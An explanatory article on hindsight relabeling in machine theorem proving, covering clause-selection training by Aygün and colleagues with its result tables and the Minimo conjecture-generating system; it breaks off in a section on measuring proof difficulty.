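# Hindsight relabeling: turning failed proof searches into new training theorems

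## What can a failed proof search teach?

Hindsight relabeling is a method for training computer programs that search for mathematical proofs. Such a program starts from a statement, its original goal, and tries one logical step after another until it completes a proof or runs out of time. Usually it runs out of time, but by then it has often proved several other statements, called its reached theorems. Hindsight relabeling replaces the original goal with one of these theorems, so that the steps the program took become a correct proof it can train on.

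The method comes from 2017 robotics research, and by 2021 researchers had applied it to theorem proving. How much it helps depends on the true statements that a failed search produces. Many of them are trivial, and none is the theorem the search was meant to prove.

### Formal proofs and how a program searches for them

A formal proof spells out every inference, so that a program can check it mechanically. Ota, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, work with a very small example, a Hilbert system for propositional logic. It has three axioms and a single rule, modus ponens, which derives Y from X and X → Y. The first axiom is X → (Y → X), and the second is (X → (Y → Z)) → ((X → Y) → (X → Z)), where any formula may stand for each letter. Even the statement A → A takes five lines:

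1. (A → ((B → A) → A)) → ((A → (B → A)) → (A → A)), from the second axiom
2. A → ((B → A) → A), from the first axiom
3. (A → (B → A)) → (A → A), by modus ponens from lines 1 and 2
4. A → (B → A), from the first axiom
5. A → A, by modus ponens from lines 3 and 4

Every line here is itself a theorem. A search for A → A that stopped after line 3 would have missed its goal, but it would still have proved the theorem on line 3.

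Larger projects use proof assistants such as Lean, in which a person or a program enters commands, called tactics, one at a time. *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (Simon, Eble and Radons, 2026) describes this process in terms of proof states. A proof state holds one or more open goals, and a tactic turns it into another such state, reaches the finished state with no goals left, or produces an error. Let T(s, a) be the outcome of tactic a in state s. The tactics a₁, …, aₖ prove the statement in the opening state s₀ exactly when the chain s₁ = T(s₀, a₁), s₂ = T(s₁, a₂) and so on ends in the finished state. A program called the proof checker decides whether it does. Simon and colleagues bar Lean's "sorry" and "admit", placeholder commands that close a goal without proving it.

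Tactics can work backward or forward. A backward step replaces the current goal with other goals that would suffice to prove it, such as replacing "P and Q" with the separate goals P and Q. A forward step derives a new fact from facts already available, such as deriving Q from "P and Q". The five-line proof above uses only forward steps, while a Lean proof usually mixes the two.

The prover, the part of a system that searches for proofs, can try many steps at each state, so it explores a tree of alternatives. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) presents an open Lean prover that searches this way. It closely follows Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) presented in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. The tree branches for two reasons. Several tactics may apply to the same goal, and only one needs to succeed. A single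 tactic may also split a goal into parts, as induction does with its base case and inductive case, and then every part needs a proof.

Two learned functions guide which branches of the search tree to expand. The policy gives each possible next step a probability. The value function estimates how promising a state is. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) defines it as the probability of completing a valid proof from the steps so far. NanoProof's version predicts the depth of the remaining proof, so that shorter proofs score better.

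### Why most searches leave no training signal

Both functions need examples, and finished proofs are the obvious choice. NanoProof stores its successful proofs in a buffer and trains on samples from it. A search that ends without a proof adds nothing to the buffer, however much computing it used. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and reward, call this a sparse reward because the learner receives a signal only when it reaches the goal.

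Rewards in theorem proving can be very sparse. Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, cite an earlier system in which 98.5% of the computing spent on sampling proofs produced no successful proof. They also measured the problem in a model trained by expert iteration, a loop of generating proofs and retraining on the correct ones. When the model could prove about 11.4% of a large collection of statements, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at the remaining statements produced a correct proof, or about one in 19,000.

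A prover can learn a little from a failed search by treating the states it visited as bad ones. But if the search ran out of time, those states may have been only two steps from a proof. And when the original goal is false, as many machine-made conjectures are, the prover cannot learn from the failure which steps a good proof would have used.

Aygün, Orseau and colleagues (2021) describe a further problem in *Proving Theorems using Incremental Learning and Hindsight Experience Replay*. A prover that learns only from its successes needs problems of gradually rising difficulty, and a given collection may not contain them. If there is a gap between the theorems it can prove and the next hardest ones, it stops finding new proofs and learning stalls. If every theorem is too hard for the untrained prover, learning never starts. NanoProof lowers the sampling weight of theorems it still hasn't proved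 after a number of attempts. This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but it leaves the hard theorems mostly unattempted.

### Hindsight experience replay

Robotics had the same problem. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) explain their solution with the example of a hockey player who shoots at the net and misses to the right. A standard learning algorithm learns little or nothing from the miss. But the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right. By treating that spot as the target, the player can learn how to hit it, and the next target may well be there.

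The algorithm stores each step of an attempt with the goal the learner was pursuing, then stores it again with one or more goals that the attempt did reach, recomputing the reward for each. For this to make sense, the policy must receive the goal as an input along with the current state, so that it learns how to shoot at a given spot rather than to shoot the same way every time. It must also be easy to find, for any state, a goal that the state satisfies. Finally, the goal may influence what the learner does but not how the world responds, so the puck must slide the same way wherever the net is.

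Andrychowicz and colleagues measured the effect on a toy problem. The state is a row of bits, each action flips one of them, and the learner receives a reward of −1 at every step until the row matches a target pattern. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, so an ordinary learner in practice never sees any other reward. A standard algorithm solved the task only up to 13 bits, but with hindsight replay it solved the task up to 50. They then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, to slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, and to pick up a box and place it. The arm learned all three tasks almost perfectly with hindsight replay but mastered none without it.

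Two further results on hindsight replay are relevant to proofs. First, it helped even when every training attempt had the same goal, so practicing on unimportant goals can improve performance on one that matters. Second, the best substitute goals were states that the same attempt reached a little later, and the worst were states drawn at random from all of training. Performance fell with more than eight substitute goals for each original one, because too little of the data still concerned the original goals.

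### From missed shots to missed theorems

Proof search meets the same conditions rather well. The policy can take the goal as an input, and the rules of logic do not depend on the goal. For example, Q follows from "P and Q" whatever the policy is trying to prove. Training can even be simpler than in robotics, because a relabeled proof is a worked example that the policy can learn to imitate directly, without estimating a reward.

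A statement reached in the middle of a proof may be true only under assumptions that the search made earlier, whereas a puck's final position doesn't depend on any assumptions.

For example, suppose the original goal is "P and Q implies R". This is not a theorem, because R can be false when P and Q are both true, so the search must fail. The prover assumes P and Q and tries to prove R, as it would with any implication. It takes three forward steps and then gets stuck.

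| Step of the search | Goal in the original search | Goal after relabeling |
|---|---|---|
| Start | P and Q implies R | P and Q implies Q and P |
| Assume "P and Q" | R | Q and P |
| From the assumption, derive Q | R | Q and P |
| From the assumption, derive P | R | Q and P |
| Combine them into "Q and P" | R, still open | none left |

Only the goal differs between the two columns. Under the new goal, the steps form a complete proof, and each row but the last gives the policy one example of the right next step for a given state and goal.

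A relabeled theorem must include the assumptions used to derive its conclusion. The prover derived "Q and P" from the assumption "P and Q", so the relabeled theorem is "P and Q implies Q and P". "Q and P" alone is not a theorem, because it is false whenever Q is false. The relabeled theorem must also include any variables and side conditions. If a search about an arbitrary whole number n assumes that n is greater than 0 and derives that n is at least 1, then the relabeled theorem is "for every whole number n, if n is greater than 0, then n is at least 1".

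The relabeled theorem needs only the assumptions that the derivation used. If the original goal had been "P and Q implies that S implies R", the search would also have assumed S but never used it. Keeping S in the relabeled theorem would be correct, but it would make the theorem weaker. A relabeling program therefore traces the derivation back from the statement that the search reached, and drops any assumptions and steps that the statement doesn't depend on. In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) clean up their relabeled proofs this way before training on them.

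Some systems search without making any assumptions. The search by Ota and colleagues starts with nothing and can add only axioms, earlier theorems and the results of modus ponens, so every formula it reaches is a theorem.

### Correct theorems and useful ones

If the checker accepts a relabeled proof, and the checker and the software around it work correctly, the relabeled theorem follows from the axioms and no human has to review it. Kripner and Straka found invalid proofs that their interface to Lean had accepted, and they now verify every proof again as a standalone Lean file. Relabeling is another reason to recheck proofs, because it changes goals and deletes steps after the search ends. If a program left out the assumption in the example above, it would submit "Q and P" as a theorem, and a second check would catch the error.

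The checker does not assess anything else about the theorem. The theorem may already be known. Poesia and colleagues kept only proofs of statements they had not seen before, because their searches so often rediscovered facts like 0 = 0. Even that filter lets through many statements that are new only as strings of symbols. Ota and colleagues give the example of (A → B) → (A → B), which is A → A with "A → B" written in place of A.

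The theorem may also be too easy to teach the prover much. Dong and Ma grant that relabeling makes training more efficient, but they argue that the theorems a search reaches are most likely easier than the statements it was attempting, so the difficulty of the original collection still limits how good the prover can become. They give no measurement to support this. Andrychowicz and colleagues saw the easiness of early goals as an advantage, because a learner reaches harder goals as it improves, so its training problems get harder without anyone arranging it. Both can be right, since a prover needs easy theorems when it is untrained and stops benefiting from them once it is strong.

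A difficult theorem isn't necessarily worth learning from either. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trained a model to invent Lean problems for a prover. They found that, without a check on quality, the model drifted towards convoluted statements that did not help the prover with the problems it was meant to solve. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, start from the same concern about artificially complex theorems. Both works study invented statements rather than statements reached during a proof search, but in either case a proof can pass Lean's check without the theorem being useful for training.

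How much this matters depends on how a system uses its reached theorems. The most direct of the three main uses is to train the prover, as Aygün and colleagues do with the clauses, or basic logical formulas, that their searches derive. Minimo, built by Poesia and colleagues, also uses its reached theorems to train its conjecturer, the part that proposes statements for the prover to attempt. Ota and colleagues add a selected few to a lemma library, a stored set of proven statements that later searches can use as single steps.

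A dull theorem does limited harm in the first use, where it takes some training time and may still show the policy a sound step. A conjecturer that trains on dull theorems is likely to propose more of them. In a lemma library, a useless entry gives the prover one more option to consider at every step of every later search. This may be why Ota and colleagues kept only 38 of the tens of thousands of theorems they could choose from.

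## How are derived clauses turned into training goals?

Aygün and colleagues applied relabeling to provers that assume the statement to be proved is false and derive consequences until they reach a contradiction. A failed search can produce thousands of these consequences, and relabeling can turn each one into a training goal.

Aygün and colleagues published the method twice. Their 2021 preprint uses a simple prover they wrote themselves. Their 2022 paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, uses a stripped-down form of E, a leading prover with many hand-written heuristics. They also tested the two versions on different problems, so the scores are not comparable.

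### Proof by contradiction

In a small example from the preprint, the axioms state that a parent's parent is a grandparent, that Alice is Bob's parent, and that Bob is Charlie's parent. The task is to prove that Alice is somebody's grandparent.

The prover first rewrites everything as clauses. A clause is a list of basic statements, some of them negated, joined by "or". In the table below, ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", and capital letters are variables that can stand for anyone. The rule about grandparents becomes C1, because "if P then Q" means "not P, or Q". The prover also adds C4, the negation of the statement to be proved.

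| Clause | Formula | Meaning | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | ¬parent(X, Y) ∨ ¬parent(Y, Z) ∨ grandparent(X, Z) | A parent's parent is a grandparent | Axiom |
| C2 | parent(alice, bob) | Alice is Bob's parent | Axiom |
| C3 | parent(bob, charlie) | Bob is Charlie's parent | Axiom |
| C4 | ¬grandparent(alice, A) | Alice is nobody's grandparent | Negated conjecture |
| C5 | ¬parent(alice, Y) ∨ ¬parent(Y, A) | No child of Alice has a child | C4 and C1 |
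| C6 | ¬parent(bob, A) | Bob has no children | C5 and C2 |
| Empty clause | | Contradiction | C6 and C3 |

The last three rows come from a rule called resolution. It takes two clauses, one containing a statement that the other negates, deletes that statement from both, and joins what remains. It can fill in variables first to make the two statements match. For example, C1 contains grandparent(X, Z) and C4 contains ¬grandparent(alice, A). These match if X is Alice and Z is A, and the rest of C1 then becomes C5. Resolving C5 with C2 replaces Y with Bob and leaves C6. C6 contradicts C3, so resolving those two leaves a clause with no parts. A clause is true only when at least one of its parts is true, so this one cannot be true, and C4 must be wrong.

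A second rule, factoring, merges two parts of a single clause when substituting for variables can make them identical. The two rules derive only what follows from the input clauses. If the input clauses contradict each other, some sequence of these steps reaches the empty clause.

### Choosing the next clause

Finding that sequence is hard because resolution can also derive many other clauses from the input clauses. For instance, resolving C1 with C2 gives clause C7, ¬parent(bob, Z) ∨ grandparent(alice, Z), which means that any child of Bob is a grandchild of Alice. The proof in the table doesn't use C7.

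The prover organizes its search with a given-clause loop. It keeps a list of candidates, which starts with all the input clauses, and an initially empty list of active clauses. In each round it picks one candidate, the given clause, and derives everything that follows in one step from that clause, either alone or with an active clause. It then adds the results to the candidates and moves the given clause to the active list. The prover also discards clauses that are true by their form alone and clauses that are special cases of others. If the candidates run out before the empty clause appears, the input clauses are consistent and the conjecture does not follow from the axioms.

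*Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* (Suda, 2025) calls the choice of which candidate clause to pick next arguably the most important one in such provers. A perfect rule would pick only clauses that end up in the proof. Conventional provers mostly favor old clauses, so that every clause is eventually picked, and short ones, because the empty clause is the shortest of all. Aygün and colleagues keep both rules and add a score from a neural network. In every 13 picks, their prover on average takes the oldest candidate once, the shortest three times and the one with the best score nine times.

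Earlier researchers trained such networks on finished proofs, using the clauses in each proof as positive examples and all other clauses from the same search as negative ones. But a proof often has only a few dozen steps, so it supplies few positive examples, and a failed search supplies none.

### From a derived clause to a training goal

With relabeling, a failed search supplies positive examples too. Any clause D that the prover derived follows from the input clauses, so adding "not D" to them must produce a contradiction. The prover already has most of the proof, because it has derived D and only needs to resolve D against its negation.

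Suppose the search in the example ran out of time just after deriving C6, one step short of success. C6 means that Bob has no children. Its negation is that Bob has a child, written parent(bob, k), where k is a new name for that child. Resolving C6 with its negation gives the empty clause in one step. C5 has two parts, so its negation consists of two clauses, parent(alice, k) and parent(k, m), and the contradiction takes two steps.

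The ancestors of a clause are the clauses it was derived from, the clauses those were derived from, and so on back to the inputs. The goal's ancestors become positive examples, and derived clauses that are not its ancestors become negative examples. For example, when the goal is C6, the network should give high scores to C1, C2, C4 and C5.

Some of the negative labels are misleading. Resolving C7 with C4 also gives C6 in one step, and that route is as long as the one in the table. But if the search derived C6 from C5, then C7 is not among C6's ancestors and is labeled useless for reaching it. Aygün and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in training on finished proofs, where a clause labeled negative may belong to another proof. They argue that the negative labels still help because they make the positive examples stand out.

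The prover never needs to carry out the extra steps with "not D". During training, the network receives D as its target clause and learns to predict whether a given clause helps derive it. In an actual proof search, the target is the empty clause.

### When the input clauses contradict each other

A derived clause may be false in the situation the axioms describe. C6 means that Bob has no children, but according to C3, Charlie is his child. The prover could derive C6 only because it had assumed, in C4, that Alice has no grandchildren. The correct reached theorem is therefore that if Alice is Bob's parent and has no grandchildren, then Bob has no children. C7, however, follows from the axioms alone, so it is true of the family whether or not Alice has grandchildren.

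The method keeps track of this condition by giving the network the negated conjecture along with the goal. A system that stored reached theorems for later use could keep C7 unchanged, but not C6.

There is a further complication when the conjecture is true, because the input clauses then contradict each other and so imply everything. Together, C1 to C4 imply that Bob has no children, that he has ten, and that Charlie is Alice's parent. The statement "the input clauses imply D" is therefore trivially true for any D. A prover could refute the input clauses plus "not D" without using "not D", by finding the contradiction already present in the input clauses.

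The relabeled example is still useful because it records how the search derived C5 from C1 and C4, then used C5 to derive C6. A proof of the original conjecture may need the same steps. But the network learns only which clauses lead to which others, not that C6 is a fact about families. A training goal here is often more like an intermediate step than a theorem that a mathematician would want to keep. If the conjecture is false, the input clauses are consistent, and "the input clauses imply D" is then a substantive claim.

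### Choosing among millions of examples

Relabeling turns a shortage of training examples into an excess. If a search generates n clauses, each can serve as a goal, and for each goal, every clause can be labeled as an ancestor or not. This gives about n² pairs of a clause and a goal. A search that generates 5,000 clauses yields about 25 million pairs, far more than the network can train on.

Picking goals at random would work badly, because the number of possible clauses grows exponentially with their size. A clause's size is the number of symbols in it, counting repetitions, so parent(X, bob) has size 3. Aygün and colleagues often saw clauses with sizes above 300 and some above 6,000. A random sample would consist mostly of large clauses, but small ones are probably more relevant to reaching the empty clause, which has size 0.

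They therefore fix a weight for each size s:

w(s) = 1/ln(s + e) − 1/ln(s + e + 1)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and e is its base, about 2.718. The weights add up to 1 because neighboring terms cancel. The second term of w(0), 1/ln(e + 1), is also the first term of w(1), and each later pair of weights shares a term in the same way. Since ln(e) is 1, the sum from w(0) to w(n) is 1 − 1/ln(n + 1 + e), which approaches 1 as n grows. By the same cancellation, the total weight of all sizes from s upward is 1/ln(s + e).

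| Size s | Weight w(s) | Total weight of size s and above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.239 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.117 | 76% |
| 2 | 0.071 | 64% |
| 3 | 0.049 | 57% |
| 10 | 0.011 | 39% |
| 100 | 0.00045 | 22% |
| 300 | 0.00010 | 18% |

A goal of size 3 gets about 480 times the weight of a goal of size 300, but sizes of 100 and above together still get more than a fifth of the total weight. Only the empty clause has size 0, so the largest weight applies only when a search has found a real proof.

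After each search, the program estimates how many examples the network can train on. For each clause size that occurred, it multiplies this estimate by the size's weight and rounds up to get the number of goals, so every size gets at least one. If the estimate is 1,000, size 3 gets 49 goals and size 300 gets one. For each goal, the program draws one ancestor as a positive example and one other derived clause as a negative example, to keep the two kinds balanced.

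### The scoring network and its time limits

The network's inputs are the clause to score, the goal clause and the clauses of the negated conjecture. The program turns each into a graph, with nodes for the clause, its parts, the terms inside them and the variables. Each node's label gives the input it belongs to, its type, whether it is in a negated part, and which symbol and argument position it represents. A transformer, the type of network used in modern language models, processes the nodes and outputs the probability that the clause will help to reach the goal.

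The networks do not take the axioms as input. Aygün and colleagues train separate networks for each domain, a group of problems with the same axioms, so a network can learn the effects of the axioms during training. They also leave out the active clauses to keep the input small, although those clauses affect how useful a candidate is.

The network takes at most 128 nodes as input. If the three inputs exceed that limit, the clause to score comes first, then the goal, then the negated conjecture. A goal with 300 symbols doesn't fit, so the network receives only part of it. Because the sampling rule has a heavy tail, some of the training uses such truncated goals.

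Learning also depends on how long each search may run. Nobody knows in advance which problems are easy, so a scheduler gives every problem attempts of 3 seconds, 6 seconds, 12 seconds and so on, up to a limit of one hour. It spends about the same total time on each length, so a problem gets about four 3-second attempts for every 12-second one. Easy problems produce proofs early, and hard ones get another chance after the network has improved. The scheduler keeps retrying a problem even after the prover finds a proof, in case there is a shorter one.

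For each domain, 1,000 processes search for proofs while ten networks train on the results. Each attempt uses one of the networks, which start from different random settings, and this makes the searches more varied. The searches ignore the networks for the first 1,000 training updates because the networks' scores are still mostly random.

### What relabeling added in the preprint

In the preprint, Aygün and colleagues tested the system on 1,116 problems from TPTP, a standard library of problems for automated provers. The problems came from 20 domains, each with fewer than 1,000 axioms, and none used the equality sign. The researchers trained the system on each domain for seven days and counted every problem it proved during training. They also repeated the training without relabeling, so the network learned only from proofs of the original problems.

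The aim was to prove as many of the given problems as possible. There was no separate test set, so the counts do not measure how well a trained network would handle new problems.

They also ran E for up to seven days on each problem and combined the results of several modes and time limits. The table gives the number of problems proved in seven of the domains and in all 20.

| Domain | Problems | Basic prover | Learning without relabeling | Learning with relabeling | E, one hour | E, seven days |
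|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field theory (FLD1) | 135 | 9 | 12 | 66 | 69 | 75 |
| Field theory (FLD2) | 143 | 6 | 8 | 86 | 87 | 97 |
| Logic calculi (LCL4) | 168 | 35 | 120 | 155 | 134 | 153 |
| Number theory (NUM9) | 36 | 4 | 9 | 19 | 25 | 25 |
| Medicine (MED1) | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Planning (PLA1) | 26 | 3 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Geometry (GEO6) | 164 | 86 | 164 | 164 | 164 | 164 |
| All 20 domains | 1,116 | 490 | 753 | 949 | 935 | 972 |

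Relabeling raised the total number of proofs from 753 to 949. Of the 196 additional proofs, 132 were in the two field-theory domains and 35 were in LCL4. Relabeling did not change the count in 12 of the 20 domains.

Learning without relabeling made little or no progress where the basic prover was weak. In the medicine domain, the basic prover found no proofs, so learning from proofs never began, while the version with relabeling proved all nine problems. In the two field theory domains, learning from proofs raised the number of problems proved only from nine to twelve in one and from six to eight in the other.

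A small number of initial proofs doesn't fully explain these stalls. In the planning domain, the basic prover found only three proofs, yet learning from proofs alone was enough to find all 26. The difference may be that the planning problems get harder gradually, so each new proof helps with the next, while the field-theory problems have a large gap in difficulty after the easiest ones. This would fit Aygün and colleagues' view that such gaps stop a learner that depends on its own successes. They had earlier tried to fill the gaps with synthetic theorems, but these can be very different from the problems the prover has to solve, whereas reached theorems come from attempts at those problems.

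Even with relabeling, the system proved only 19 of the 36 problems in NUM9, compared with 25 for E, and about half of those in FLD1.

### How the trained prover compared with E

The trained prover found slightly more proofs overall than E did in one hour and slightly fewer than E did in seven days. It beat E's seven-day result in three domains and equaled it in 13. This is a strong result for a system that began with a very simple search method, but it took much more computing. Training used 1,000 processors per domain for seven days, or about 140,000 processor-days in total, while all the runs of E together took at most about 29,000.

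E generated clauses 25.6 times as fast. To match its results in an hour, the trained prover had to choose far better clauses.

The trained prover's best proof was also shorter than E's for 921 of the 941 problems that both systems proved. E's was shorter for nine, and the lengths were equal for 11. Some of the trained prover's advantage comes from repeated searching, because it kept returning to problems it had already solved, and its proofs became 13% shorter on average after the first success. Aygün and colleagues compared proof lengths only with E's, so their figures don't measure how much relabeling contributed.

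### The 2022 version with E as its base

For the ICML version, Aygün and colleagues replaced E's own rules for scoring clauses with their network. They kept the rest of E, so this prover started out much stronger than the one in the preprint. Training again lasted seven days, but they limited each attempt to 100 seconds.

They tested it on three sets of problems from Mizar, a large library of formalized mathematics. M2k has 2,003 problems that automated provers had already solved, according to *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving* (2018). MPTP2078 has 2,078 problems, and *Learning to Guide a Saturation-Based Theorem Prover* (2021) notes that they were selected regardless of whether a prover could solve them. The third set, Mizar40, has 57,880 problems in the form that *Vampire With a Brain Is a Good ITP Hammer* (2021) uses.

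*An Ensemble Approach for Automated Theorem Proving* (Fokoue, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2023) compares the ICML results for the two smaller sets with those of two leading provers, E and Vampire, and two learned provers, TRAIL and the paper's own system, NIAGRA.

| Prover | MPTP2078 | M2k |
|---|---|---|
| TRAIL | 58.4% | 90.2% |
| Relabeling with E as its base | 68.5% | 94.6% |
| NIAGRA | 75.5% | 98.0% |
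| E | 63.7% | 97.0% |
| Vampire | 73.0% | 99.0% |

On MPTP2078, the relabeling system proved 1,424 problems and E proved 1,324. That lead is less impressive because E had a single run of 100 seconds per problem, while the relabeling system could return to each problem throughout seven days of training. On M2k, the relabeling system proved slightly fewer problems than E. Across these two sets and Mizar40, Aygün and colleagues claim only that their prover can compete with E in its best configuration. They again report that their prover's proofs were almost always shorter than E's.

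None of these comparisons isolates the effect of relabeling. The relabeling system differed from TRAIL in its network and training schedule, and either difference could explain part of its lead. The preprint's runs with and without relabeling are better evidence, though they used a weaker prover and different problems.

NIAGRA's results also suggest that relabeling matters less when the starting prover is strong. NIAGRA has the same base, E without its clause-scoring rules, but it learns from rewards for finished proofs. It solved 68.8% of the M2k problems before any training, so it had many proofs to learn from. Fokoue and colleagues credit its later gains to a better representation of clauses and to a mix of differently configured copies of E. They consider these improvements compatible with relabeling, and combining them might work better.

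Suda likewise trained a network for Vampire only on successful proofs, starting with those that Vampire's default strategy had found. On TPTP problems outside the training set, the trained version solved 20% more than the default strategy. Across all of TPTP, it solved more than 100 problems with the highest difficulty rating, about half of which had no recorded proof by any system.

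## How does a system that invents its own conjectures use relabeling?

Aygün and colleagues gave their prover a fixed collection of problems, but Minimo starts with only the axioms of a domain. It invents statements, tries to prove them and trains on the results. Relabeling gives the policy correct proofs to imitate and the conjecturer examples of provable statements.

Poesia and colleagues presented Minimo at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2024. The name is short for "Mathematics from Intrinsic Motivation". In reinforcement learning, intrinsic motivation means that a learner sets its own goals instead of working towards a reward that somebody else defined. Minimo's goal is to find statements that are hard for its own prover but still provable. Each round of training has five stages:

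1. The conjecturer writes a batch of conjectures.
2. The prover searches for a proof of each one.
3. The program goes back through the searches and collects reached theorems.
4. It labels the proven statements by difficulty.
5. It trains the model on the proofs and on the labeled statements.

Minimo uses a single small language model as the conjecturer, the policy and the value function. The model's parameters start out random, so at first it has no mathematical knowledge and cannot even write the notation. Most language-model provers for Lean start from a model pretrained on large amounts of human text and code, which makes it hard to tell what they learned from their own searches. Starting from random parameters avoids that problem, but Minimo has to produce usable conjectures before it has learned anything.

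### Writing well-formed conjectures

A random string of symbols is almost never a mathematical statement, so Minimo uses the types of the symbols to restrict what the model can write. A type is the kind of thing a symbol stands for, such as a natural number or a proposition.

Minimo's formal language, Peano, comes from Poesia and Goodman (2022). One of their examples is the relation "less than or equal to", which takes two natural numbers and yields a proposition. Suppose the model begins a conjecture with this relation. A natural number must come next, so the program allows only 0, 1, the successor function (which adds one to a number) or a variable that stands for a natural number, and sets the probability of everything else to zero. If the model picks the successor function, it must then supply a number for the function to act on. This continues until the statement is complete.

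The resulting conjecture is always well formed, even when the model's choices are close to random, but it may be false. The types rule out nonsense such as "0 ≤ (1 = 1)", which compares a number with a proposition, but they allow "1 ≤ 0" and "2 + 1 = 0". The prover has to determine whether a conjecture is true.

### Searching for a proof in Peano

An untrained policy has similar difficulty with proof steps. In Lean, infinitely many next steps are valid, because a single step can introduce an arbitrarily complicated expression. A program must therefore write each step itself, which it usually learns to do from human proofs. Poesia and Goodman designed Peano so that a program can choose each step from a finite list instead.

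Peano keeps each proof step small. A proof state contains the objects constructed so far, which include numbers, assumptions and proofs of intermediate facts. A forward step applies one function or axiom to objects already in the state. For example, suppose the state contains 0 and 1, and the program chooses the axiom that 0 is less than or equal to every natural number. The axiom takes one number, so there are two possible results, 0 ≤ 0 and 0 ≤ 1. Peano lists both and the program picks one. Complicated expressions are still possible, but they take several steps.

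A finite list can still be long, and it grows as the proof adds more objects. Poesia and Goodman estimated that a program choosing steps at random would find the shortest solution of x + 1 = 2 about once in a trillion attempts. Their learner, which used an existing reinforcement learning method, solved exercises from the first two of five sections of a school algebra course but made almost no progress on the other three. They overcame this by letting it combine steps from earlier solutions into larger steps. But it still practiced on exercises generated from human-written templates, which Minimo does not use.

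The 2022 version of Peano allowed only forward steps. This did not limit what was provable in principle, because any proof with backward steps can be rewritten without them. Minimo uses both forward and backward steps.

Minimo looks for proofs with Monte Carlo tree search. In each step, called an expansion, the program selects a proof state, lists the proof steps available there and adds the resulting states to the tree. The policy and the value function steer the selection towards promising branches, while a bonus for rarely visited states keeps the search from focusing on one branch too early.

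Peano's guarantee of correctness has one known gap. In the 2022 version, the type of all types has itself as its type, which permits a contradiction known as Girard's paradox. In principle, a system with such a contradiction can prove anything, including 2 + 1 = 0. Poesia and Goodman did not consider this a practical problem for their experiments, and a search is very unlikely to find the intricate construction that the paradox requires. Lean avoids the paradox by arranging its types in an infinite hierarchy.

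### Relabeling a search for 2 + 1 = 0

Poesia and colleagues illustrate relabeling with a search for a proof of 2 + 1 = 0. The conjecture is false, so the search must fail, but it can prove along the way that 2 + 1 = 3.

The steps below show how this could happen with the usual two axioms for addition, n + 0 = n and n + S(m) = S(n + m). S is the successor function, so 1 is S(0) and 3 is S(2).

| Step | New fact | Reason | Needed for 2 + 1 = 3? |
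|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 = 0 | Everything equals itself | No |
| 2 | 2 + S(0) = S(2 + 0) | Second axiom | Yes |
| 3 | 2 + 0 = 2 | First axiom | Yes |
| 4 | 2 + S(0) = S(2) | Replace 2 + 0 with 2 in step 2 | Yes |

The last fact is 2 + 1 = 3 in the notation of the axioms. To turn it into a training example, the program starts at the point in the search tree where a forward step produced the proof, here step 4. It then walks up the tree towards the original goal until it meets a backward step or reaches the top. This example has no backward steps, so it reaches the top. It replaces the goal 2 + 1 = 0 with 2 + 1 = 3 along that path. Finally, it deletes the steps that the new theorem does not depend on, which removes step 1 and leaves a three-step proof.

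The walk stops at a backward step because that step only makes sense for the goal it was applied to. Suppose the original goal was a statement about all natural numbers, and the search used induction, which replaced the goal with a base case and an inductive case. If the search then proved 2 + 1 = 3 while working on the base case, the induction would not belong in a proof of this new theorem. The forward steps below it would still be correct, because they don't depend on the goal.

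This rule also limits which theorems relabeling can supply. A relabeled proof consists of forward steps, so relabeling will rarely produce a theorem whose natural proof begins with induction. The prover has to set out to prove it. For example, n + 0 = n is an axiom, but proving 0 + n = n normally takes induction. A search can easily reach 0 + 2 = 2 by forward steps, but not the general law.

The program can turn the other facts in the table, 0 = 0, 2 + 1 = S(2 + 0) and 2 + 0 = 2, into goals in the same way, so this short failed search yields four theorems. A search with hundreds of expansions can yield many more, but other searches will already have found a large share of them.

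Minimo removes these repeats by filtering out statements it has already seen, so it also discards any shorter proof that a later search finds for a known theorem. Aygün and colleagues, by contrast, kept searching for shorter proofs of problems they had already solved.

### Assumptions in relabeled theorems

The theorem 2 + 1 = 3 is true without any assumptions, but many theorems that a search reaches hold only under assumptions it made earlier. For example, a search for a proof of "for every natural number n, if n = 0, then n + 1 = 0" can assume n = 0 and derive n + 1 = 0 + 1, which is false for every other n.

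Poesia and colleagues do not explain how such assumptions enter the relabeled statement, and neither does the documentation for their public code. Whether the assumptions are included matters more for the conjecturer than for the policy. When the policy trains on a step, its input is the whole proof state, which includes the assumption n = 0 along with the goal, so the step is correct even if the goal is written as just n + 1 = 0 + 1. But the conjecturer learns to write statements that stand alone, so without the assumption it would be training on an equation that is not a theorem.

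Rechecking the proof on its own would catch this mistake. A Peano proof is a program that takes each assumption as an input, and here one input would be missing. The same problem can arise with facts that the search derived before the last backward step. A relabeled proof that uses such a fact must either include the fact's derivation or state the fact as an assumption.

The objects the search has introduced also determine how general the theorems it reaches can be. If the proof state contains only particular numbers, forward steps can reach only facts about particular numbers, such as 2 + 1 = 3. To reach a fact about every n, the search must first introduce n as an arbitrary number.

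Invented conjectures often have strange assumptions, such as 0 = 1. From that assumption, the search could derive 1 = 2 by adding one to both sides. The relabeled theorem, "if 0 = 1, then 1 = 2", would be correct but of little interest. Human-made problem collections contain few statements like this, but nothing prevents a conjecturer that starts from random parameters from producing them.

### Measuring the difficulty of a proof

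Minimo needs to tell trivial theorems from challenging ones without human help. Failed proof searches are a poor measure of difficulty because the conjecture may be false rather than hard. A conjecturer rewarded for making the prover fail could write false statements like 2 + 1 = 0.

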